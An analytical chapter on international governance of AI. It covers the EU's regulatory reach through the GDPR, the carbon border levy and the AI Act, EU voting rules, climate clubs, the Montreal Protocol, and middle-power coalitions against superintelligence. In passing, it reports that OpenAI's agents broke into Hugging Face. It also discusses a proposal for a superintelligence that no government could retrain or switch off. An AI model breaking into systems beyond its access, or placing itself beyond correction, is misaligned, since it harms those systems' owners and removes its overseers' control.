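Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explained how a company that changes its products to sell them in Europe may end up selling the same products everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the *de facto* Brussels Effect. In the *de jure* version, foreign governments copy the EU's laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for becoming a global regulator, and thinks that only the EU meets them all:

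- The market must be large. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and few global companies can afford to give them up.
- The regulator must be capable, with the expertise and legal power to write detailed rules and punish companies that break them.
- The rules must be strict, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies weaker ones too.
- The targets must be unable to move away. Consumers mostly stay where they live, but investors can move their money to avoid a financial rule.
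- Companies must be unwilling to split their products by market. A separate version may be technically difficult or expensive, or may annoy the customers who get the worse one.

The last condition determines whether a rule spreads. Suppose an American company makes a profit of €100 million a year in Europe, and obeying a new EU rule there would cost it €30 million a year. Applying the rule to its customers elsewhere would cost another €50 million. If a separate European version cost €60 million a year to maintain, the company would apply the rule everywhere. If it cost €10 million, the company would maintain the separate version, and only Europeans would benefit. If obeying the rule in Europe alone cost more than €100 million, the company would do better to leave the European market.

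### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) reports that by March 2026 European authorities had issued 833 fines, worth just over €3 billion, for using data without a sufficient legal basis. The GDPR clearly meets Bradford's first four conditions, but researchers disagree about whether it meets the fifth.

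*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75 per cent of the companies sampled used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter, however, followed the policies of about 700 online services for two years and reported in ProMarket that American services with many European users generally revised their policies, but worded them so that some of the most important rights applied only to Europeans. Google and Facebook, which announced changes worldwide, were exceptions. The two findings are compatible, since a company can publish one policy for everyone that gives extra rights to Europeans.

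Studies of what websites do also show mixed results. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that even sites aimed at audiences outside the EU used fewer third-party technology companies after the GDPR took effect. Google gained market share as its smaller rivals lost it. Yu and colleagues visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries. On 28 per cent of them, a cookie consent banner appeared in all ten, but the sites connected to half as many trackers when the visitor was in an EU country. The researchers call this a "Brussels shield", because the law mainly protects Europeans. Companies lose little by showing everyone a banner, but they earn money from tracking and mostly continue it where they can.

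Governments have copied the law too. Brazil and South Korea, for instance, require people's consent before companies track them. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that such rules spread without the democratic participation of the people they affect. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) adds that a company's compliance doesn't make a rule legitimate, because the company may just be afraid of losing customers. Bradford answers that foreign governments copy the EU only when their own citizens think well of its example. That is a reasonable defence of a law passed by Brazil's elected congress, but it doesn't apply when an American company decides on its own to follow European rules in Brazil.

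### The carbon border levy

European factories must pay for much of the carbon dioxide they emit, which gives them a reason to move abroad. The EU's carbon border levy is meant to remove that reason. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from producing these goods. The charge will rise until 2034, as the EU withdraws the free emission permits it gives its own industries.

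Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80 a tonne. At the full rate, the importer would owe €160 under the EU's carbon levy on imports. If the exporting country had already charged €30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer could deduct €60 and would pay €100. A foreign government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a large share of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market. India has objected to the levy, and Russia has challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

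A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can easily send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions. The levy also does nothing about a foreign power station that supplies only local homes. The EU itself emits only about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. The levy can contribute modestly to an aggregate effort, mainly by persuading other governments to tax carbon.

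### The AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are more relevant to existential threats.

*Article 51* of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities are high enough, which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold and is supposed to adjust it as training methods improve.

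*Article 55* requires the companies that provide these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models against theft and attack. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the systemic risks include help with biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

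The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to take a model off the market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

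The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national governments that were slow to set up their supervisors. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point. The delay doesn't affect the rules for the most capable models.

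There is little evidence so far that the AI Act has changed what companies do outside Europe. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still used the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy documents, but that only Mistral, which is French, referred to the AI Act. However, the effects of a safety law might not appear in privacy documents. A company that tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before selling it in Europe need not repeat the test for American users, and any fault it corrects in the model is corrected for everyone. Safety testing may therefore be harder to confine to Europe than privacy rights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act.

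Other companies have resisted or stayed away. Meta hasn't signed the code, and X signed only its safety and security chapter (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In June 2026 Apple said that it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributes delays in releasing language models to data protection rules. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said that it would pay "a very big price".

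Keeping an AI model off the European market can protect Europeans from privacy violations, but a terrorist on another continent could still use the model to design a virus that spreads to Europe.

### Where access to the market is not enough

*Article 2* of the AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states insisted on keeping control of their own security, so the exemption covers the French army as well as the Chinese and American ones. Even without the exemption, a foreign army that sells nothing in Europe could ignore the law.

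The Act is harder to apply to closed laboratories, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. A company could in principle keep its most dangerous system for its own researchers and sell Europeans an older one. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the law may still cover models never released to the public, and the duty to assess systemic risks does include risks from development. But the Commission would first have to know that the secret model existed, and it could not apply the Act in this way to a laboratory that stayed out of the European market altogether.

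The penalties are also small compared with what a company or state might expect to gain from superintelligence. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion. Losing its European customers would hurt more, but not enough to deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy. Europe's control of chipmaking machines gives it more leverage over such a company, although the Dutch government, rather than the EU, issues the export licences for the most important machines.

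Bradford expects the EU to turn to treaties where its market power doesn't reach, and it has begun to do so on AI. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

### How 27 governments decide

Most international agreements bind only states, which must then pass their own laws. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that an EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly to companies and individuals, who can rely on it in national courts.

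Most EU laws need the agreement of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, where each national government has a vote. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Blocking a law on population grounds takes at least four states, so three large countries cannot do it alone.

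Suppose the Commission proposes that its AI Office should inspect large data centres without notice. The table shows three possible votes.

| Governments in favour | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Portugal, Greece, Ireland, Slovenia, Latvia, Estonia, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta | 15 | 72% | Passes |
| All except Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53% | Passes, because three states can't block it |
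| All except Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53% | Fails |

In the first case, Poland, Sweden and ten other countries would have to admit inspectors they had voted against. In the last case, Malta's population of half a million would decide the outcome.

Foreign policy, taxes and changes to the EU's treaties need unanimity, so any one government can block them. In 1992 the Commission proposed a common tax on carbon and energy, but governments could not agree unanimously. The EU later created a market in emission permits instead, which needed only a qualified majority. Similarly, sanctions on Russia had to be renewed unanimously every six months, and Hungary might have refused. So in December 2025 the other governments used an emergency economic power to freeze Russia's central bank assets indefinitely by qualified majority.

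Outvoted governments don't always comply with EU decisions. In September 2015 the Council voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the objections of Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Under this decision and an earlier one, members had planned to move 160,000 people but moved only about 35,000, none of them to Hungary. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary, Poland and Czechia had broken the law, but by then the scheme had expired.

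### The EU on the four steps

The EU is weakest at detection, because it depends on national governments and companies to tell it what is happening. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Office has since been more active. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed. But an open letter that Uuk describes warns that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. The AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team, and would need more to check those declarations itself.

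The European Union usually makes decisions slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add the rules for general-purpose models later. Those rules became enforceable more than five years after the proposal. The EU can act much faster in an emergency. In July 2020, after four days of talks, the leaders of all 27 countries agreed to borrow €750 billion together to recover from the pandemic.

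That loan was exceptional, as the EU's ordinary budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' national income. The EU also has no army. During the pandemic the Commission bought vaccines for all its members, so Malta didn't have to bid against Germany. It also let governments restrict exports, and in March 2021 Italy stopped a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. The EU shared vaccines fairly among its members but, like most national governments, gave its own people priority.

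The EU is better at securing compliance from its members than any other international organisation. In June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each day it continued to break EU asylum law. When Hungary didn't pay, the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. This works because members want the funds and access to the single market. A government that no longer wants them can leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020.

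The EU's voting rule would be difficult to use for the whole world. A law would need the support of 107 of the UN's 193 members, representing 65 per cent of the world's population. China and India have about 35 per cent of the world's people, so with two small allies they could block any law. The United States, with 4 per cent, would need many more partners to do the same, and would be very unlikely to join. The EU began with six neighbouring democracies, and its members have had seventy years to get used to being outvoted.

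### The African Union and ASEAN

The African Union has 55 members and, on paper, a power that the EU lacks. Its founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state without the government's consent to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops to protect civilians in Burundi. President Pierre Nkurunziza said Burundi would fight them, and six weeks later the other African leaders decided not to send them.

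Foreign donors pay for more than half of the African Union's budget. In 2016 its members agreed to fund it with a 0.2 per cent levy on imports, but most of them don't collect the levy. The Union's public health agency is more effective. In August 2024 it declared an emergency over mpox, a relative of smallpox, one day before WHO did, but it still relied largely on vaccines donated from outside Africa.

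The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11 members, makes decisions by consensus, and has promised not to interfere in its members' internal affairs. Its secretariat has a tiny budget because every member contributes the same amount and Laos can't afford much. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, ASEAN's leaders, including the head of the new junta, agreed on a plan to end the violence, but the junta ignored it. The other governments refused to let the junta's leader attend their summits, but ASEAN's charter has no procedure for expelling a member, and the civil war continued.

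Neither organisation could force a powerful member to give up a dangerous AI project. Yet both regions have treaties that ban nuclear weapons, and no country in either region has such weapons today. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before Africa's treaty opened for signature in 1996. This restraint was fairly easy because few governments in either region had wanted the bomb.

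## Clubs of states and coalitions of middle powers

A regional bloc makes laws only for its members, but a group of states can also influence outsiders by penalising countries that don't join or excluding them from a benefit that members share. Economists call such a group a club, and its members accept common rules in return for the benefit. Snidal's small group of states could supply a public good together, but unlike a club, it had no way to make other states contribute.

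Suppose obeying the club's rules would cost a country 30 units, while staying outside costs it 1 unit for every member that refuses to trade with it. The country does better by joining only once the club has more than 30 members, and its joining gives the next country a stronger reason to follow. The founders have to be numerous or rich enough to reach that tipping point, and they bear the costs until then.

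### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) worked out how such a club might cut emissions. Members would make their own polluters pay at least an agreed price per tonne of carbon dioxide and would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Unlike the EU's border levy, which charges for the carbon in particular goods, this tariff would penalise countries for staying out. The club works best if the threat of the tariff persuades countries to join, so that members never have to collect it.

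Nordhaus found that without a penalty, only very small groups hold together. As more countries join, the group's best carbon price rises, and so does the amount each member could save by leaving while the others stay. If the world consisted of ten identical countries, they would settle into five pairs, and the average carbon price would reach only a fifth of the best level.

A tariff changes the calculation. The table shows the United States' yearly gain or loss, in billions of 2011 dollars, if the other rich countries are members and the agreed carbon price is $25 a tonne.

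| | US joins | US stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| 4 per cent tariff on outsiders | +35.5 | −8.6 |

With no tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions inside the club and avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. Outside, it would spend $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion of damage, mostly because of other countries' efforts. The club's tariff on imports from non-members would cost the United States $15.6 billion as an outsider and bring it $36.7 billion as a member. The $36.7 billion would disappear once every country had joined, but the United States would still lose less inside the club ($1.2 billion) than outside it ($8.6 billion).

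Nordhaus then tested four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent on a model of 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With middling tariffs, a club that required a $100 price produced a lower average carbon price than one that required $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and a tariff imposed by only a few members cost them little. This seriously limits what such a club could achieve, since full participation would cut emissions by only 18 per cent at $25, against 72 per cent at $100.

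Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed for retaliation and still found that a club could work. If the EU and the United States founded it, every country would join at a carbon price of up to $53 a tonne, and global emissions would fall by 18.6 per cent. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut in emissions to 28 per cent, about two-thirds of the reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. Carbon border taxes alone would achieve 3.4 per cent of that ideal reduction.

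Trade threats can succeed without anyone carrying them out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) recalls that the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, in breach of World Trade Organization rules. The EU prepared tariffs on Florida's citrus fruit and other goods, to take effect shortly before an election year in which Florida would matter. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs just in time to avoid them.

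No climate club of Nordhaus's kind exists. The G7 set up a "Climate Club" in December 2022, and dozens of countries have joined, but it has neither a common carbon price nor a tariff. American policy since 2025 has made such a club harder to build. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and a club can't offer free trade with the American market as a reward when Washington taxes imports from nearly everyone.

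### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have, however, run a successful club to protect the ozone layer. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required members to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also agreed to list products containing CFCs and ban imports of those from non-members. A non-member could be exempted if members found that it was complying with the treaty's rules. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so non-members faced a serious loss of trade from the start.

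Poor countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts for ten years, and from 1991 a fund paid for their factories to switch to substitutes. Its founders offered $160 million for the first three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined, which both soon did. By June 2026 the fund had approved about $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

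Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without asking every parliament to ratify a new text. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the rich and the poor countries. The decision then binds even those who voted against it, which few global treaties allow.

Every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If current policies continue, the layer should return to its 1980 condition by 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Worldwide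 production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Rich members are becoming less generous to the Multilateral Fund. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that expert advisers estimated poor countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the new budget is unspent money from earlier years.

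Members have also had trouble with cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had promised to stop making, were rising. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. At the November meeting, members discussed a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

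### Why ozone was easier than climate or AI

The United States had an unusually strong reason to act on ozone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008) reproduces an official American estimate from the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If only the United States had obeyed the treaty's limits, its benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. Such estimates are uncertain, but even if the true benefits were a tenth of these figures, they would have far exceeded the cost.

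American chemical companies began to support controls in 1986, when they made progress on substitutes that they expected to sell. European governments were more cautious, and Britain wanted to protect its chemical company ICI. On climate, the positions reversed. The Kyoto Protocol looked expensive for the United States, and analysts expected much of the worst damage from warming to fall on other countries. The world will warm by about 2.6°C even if every government carries out its current climate plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that negotiators discussed in November.

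A small number of companies made most of the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and very few factories make advanced chips, so in both cases governments know where to apply controls. Superintelligence would be harder to give up, because a company that did so would have nothing comparable to sell, whereas refrigerators work about as well with a different coolant. Secret AI research would also be harder to detect than CFCs, which researchers can find by sampling the air hundreds of kilometres from the factory. The country that used the most CFCs led the campaign against them, but an AI club would probably have to begin without the two countries it most needed to restrain.

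### The G7, the G20 and BRICS

Powerful states already meet in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, any of which might found such a club. All three work by consensus, and none has a permanent secretariat. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda and its officials prepare the meetings, so priorities can change completely every year. The international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have the same weakness, according to Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

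| | Members | What it managed in a crisis | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU also attending | Froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves with its partners in 2022 | Foreign ministers issued no joint statement on COVID-19 in March 2020, because the United States wanted to call it the "Wuhan virus" |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agreed on $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy in April 2009 | Could not agree on a common position when Russia invaded Ukraine |
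| BRICS | Ten emerging economies | Offered members up to $10 billion in pandemic loans through its bank | Condemned the 2025 strikes on Iran, a member, without naming the United States or Israel |

Of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, the G7 has been the best at putting pressure on outsiders, because its members are mostly allies and control the main reserve currencies. The G20 did best in 2009, when everyone was losing money and each government could help by spending more. It did not have to punish an enemy or get anyone to give up a weapon. BRICS includes rivals, such as China and India or Iran and the United Arab Emirates, and its members agree more readily on complaints about Western power than on what to do together.

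In 2026 the G7 debated access to American AI models. That June, the United States restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The other six members would benefit from guaranteed access, but the G7 works by consensus, so they can't impose it on the United States.

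The G20's innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on new technologies on 2 September 2026. It covers worker training, intellectual property, standards, supply-chain investment and policies that favour innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a commentary that presents the statement as Trump's answer to WAICO. American and Chinese ministers' agreement on any text about AI is useful, but none of these subjects requires a country to restrain its AI development. The G20's membership is also less secure than it looks. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and Trump said South Africa would not be invited to the next one, in Miami.

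### A concert of six powers

Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan, two American foreign policy scholars, proposed a smaller group in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, made up of the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan and Russia. They called it a "concert", after the arrangement by which Europe's great powers managed their disputes following Napoleon's defeat in 1815. It would have a permanent headquarters and staff, which the G7 and G20 lack, but it would not vote or make binding decisions. Its members would talk privately and continuously, agree on rules where possible, and leave the UN to carry out what they agreed.

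The six have about 70 per cent of the world's GDP and military spending, and more than 90 per cent of its nuclear warheads. In a nuclear crisis or an AI accident, nearly everyone whose restraint mattered would be represented. But they have only about 48 per cent of the world's people. No country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia would be a member, nor would any country with a Muslim majority. Haass and Kupchan would give the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN and the Organization of American States delegations at the headquarters, but not full membership.

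Haass and Kupchan accepted this inequality because they thought a larger group would talk more and achieve less. Their defence is reasonable if the concert only holds discussions. If its members began to make rules for non-members such as Nigeria or Brazil, they would not meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of consent. The members would also need to be willing to talk to each other, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, less than a year after the article appeared, made that harder.

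### A treaty without the superpowers

Middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, could also act on their own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to do so at Davos in January 2026. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* (Emerson, 2026) argues that the United States, China and Russia are all failing the world and that the EU would have to play a major part in any such coalition.

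The most ambitious plan of this kind is a proposed treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. It would use inspections like those in MIRI's draft. MIRI's researchers wanted the United States and China to lead, but this treaty would start without them, and its members would try to draw them in. Any country could join, and the treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population.

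The first condition is much easier to meet than the second. Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom together have a GDP of about $36 trillion, nearly a third of the world's, but only about 9 per cent of its people. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A club of rich countries therefore could not start the treaty alone, which helps the treaty's legitimacy. But Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil have joined WAICO, and would presumably want something in return for opposing China, just as India and China wanted something in return for joining the ozone treaty.

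Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on which kinds of AI research crossed a line and how they would respond to each. If a country outside the inspection system crossed successive lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. They would act simultaneously so that the target could not easily retaliate against just one of them. As membership grew, countries that stayed out would lose more trade. If either China or the United States joined, for example, the other would face an embargo from most of the world economy.

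In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. That claim is legally doubtful, because the UN Charter recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", and an agreement among the members would not bind the country they attacked. Attacking would also be dangerous, because the two most likely targets have nuclear weapons.

The economic threats might fail for the same reason as Nordhaus's tariff at $100 a tonne, because complying would be very costly. If a complete embargo cost the United States 5 per cent of its GDP for three years, the country would lose about $4.6 trillion. A president who saw a one in ten chance of gaining more than $46 trillion from superintelligence would rather accept the embargo. That sum is only 18 months of American output, and someone who expected superintelligence to dominate the world economy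 would value the technology far more highly. The researchers who drafted the treaty think that diplomacy and trade could be enough if the coalition forms early, but accept that even total isolation may not deter a government that believes superintelligence is within reach.

### Bargaining for a share

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, expects American companies to build superintelligence and wants to prevent this from leaving other democracies powerless. In the first stage of his two-stage plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military strength as they can. They help the United States compete with China and demand access to the best American models in return. They can host American data centres, buy shares in AI companies, and build factories and robots that make AI more useful.

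If the United States refuses middle powers access, they need an alternative, and Davidson thinks China is the only credible one. They would have to be willing to sell China their chips and chipmaking machines. Later, when the stakes were clearer, they might demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the computers there if the United States went back on the deal.

The second stage applies if the United States pulls ahead anyway. Middle powers would ask it to slow down or, failing that, to design a superintelligence that refuses to help attack or dominate other countries. Americans could still become enormously rich. But Davidson admits that this commitment would be binding only if no future American government could retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI. The commitment would also be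 very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge both how the system had been trained and whether people could ever defeat it.

Davidson's plan conflicts with the prevention treaty on how to deal with China. Under the treaty, middle powers would withhold chips from both superpowers, whereas Davidson would have them threaten to supply whichever one treats them better. Carrying out that threat could help a second country build superintelligence sooner. Davidson acknowledges that a world with more independent powers might have more wars and more reckless racing, but thinks it would avoid depending on the health of one country's political system.

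The most modest proposal, from Brookings, is for Europe, Japan and South Korea to share the costs of big training runs, computing power and testing, and to concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system. Brookings does not call for middle powers to halt superintelligence or match American models. Governments would be the first customers. EU public bodies alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and a promise to spend part of that on shared projects would help companies borrow.

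Brookings contrasts two European projects, Airbus and the cloud computing plan Gaia-X. Airbus had binding orders from airlines and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, but it had little money and no product, and it never produced a rival to the American companies. A coalition's joint declaration to restrain AI would probably fail too if it came without staff, money or assigned duties.

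### What middle powers can withhold

Middle powers are far behind in investment. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings. The EU hopes to raise about €30 billion, roughly a twentieth as much, from governments and investors over several years for its programme of large AI data centres. Japan's best-known effort, Noetra, plans to use some 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the American government could still interfere with it.

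Obstructing the leaders would be cheaper for middle powers than catching up with them. Besides ASML's machines and Taiwan's chip factories, middle powers control several other things the leaders need. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with advanced chips, and Japan leads in the light-sensitive chemicals and silicon wafers. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge observes that countries at different points in the supply chain have different kinds of leverage, and that some have much more influence than their size would suggest.

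Members could afford to withhold all this if they shared the cost. ASML and TSMC, the main Taiwanese chipmaker, had combined sales of about $160 billion in 2025. The seven rich economies could replace all of that revenue for less than half a per cent of their GDP. The ozone fund is a precedent for such compensation, though a much smaller one.

But an embargo would work slowly, because the United States already has millions of advanced chips that would keep running. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for a given system by two-thirds every year, as in the earlier example, a fixed stock would become three times as useful each year. The United States also makes some of the parts inside ASML's machines, so its export rules can restrict where those machines are sold. Washington could try to stop the Dutch from selling to China, as it has done before, while the coalition tried to stop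 them from selling to American customers.

Europe could withhold other goods. Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) identifies 67 types of goods for which the United States depends on the EU for more than 80 per cent of its imports, and 41 for which China does. These include industrial machines, but also insulin and ingredients for medicines, and a coalition that let diabetics die to slow down a laboratory would quickly lose public support. SIPRI also warns that using trade controls more broadly as a weapon damages the legitimacy of the existing international controls on dangerous exports, which rest on shared reasons rather than on hostility to a particular country.

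France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and Davidson thinks their ability to strike back after an attack would improve their bargaining position. That ability could discourage a superpower from conquering them, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe. Britain also relies on the United States to supply and maintain its missiles, so using them as leverage against Washington would be awkward.

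Brookings argues that middle powers shouldn't use their position in the chip supply chain to apply any pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers to let mutual dependence encourage restraint on both sides. That is good advice for a coalition that wants reliable access to AI, but a coalition that wants to prevent superintelligence has to apply pressure, because the superpowers have no other reason to give up what they are racing to build.

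### Picking off members one by one

The main objection to any such coalition is that the United States or China could bribe or threaten its members one at a time. If stopping superintelligence is worth $1 trillion to Canada, and Canada's membership raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, then membership is worth $20 billion to Canada, and an American trade concession worth $30 billion would persuade it to leave. If the Netherlands left, the chance of success might fall by 30 points, so its membership would be worth $300 billion to it if it valued success as much as Canada does. The members that matter most should therefore be the hardest to bribe.

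These states are also easy to threaten. Taiwan depends on American weapons and support against China, American troops help defend South Korea and Japan, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. China has fewer security promises to withdraw than the United States, but it can close its market or withhold rare earths. A superpower needs to win over only one supplier that nobody else can replace.

Recent experience is mostly discouraging. After Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU made separate deals instead of retaliating together. Europeans did better in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight countries that opposed his demand for Greenland. The EU prepared to retaliate, and he withdrew the threat within days, although falling share prices may also have influenced him. The EU has an advantage in trade disputes because its members share a single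 trade policy, so nobody can offer France a lower tariff than they offer Germany.

The American government may already be trying to discourage independent groups. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, the department tells governments in the draft that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target is WAICO, since Kazakhstan has joined both, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. It isn't known whether the department sent the letter.

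Brookings expects Washington to respond to a serious coalition by putting conditions on chip sales, imposing tariffs on semiconductors or applying pressure through defence ties. It recommends that countries prepare by stockpiling chips, using several suppliers and choosing software that can move between cloud companies. These measures would help a country get through a few difficult months, but they would not replace American troops.

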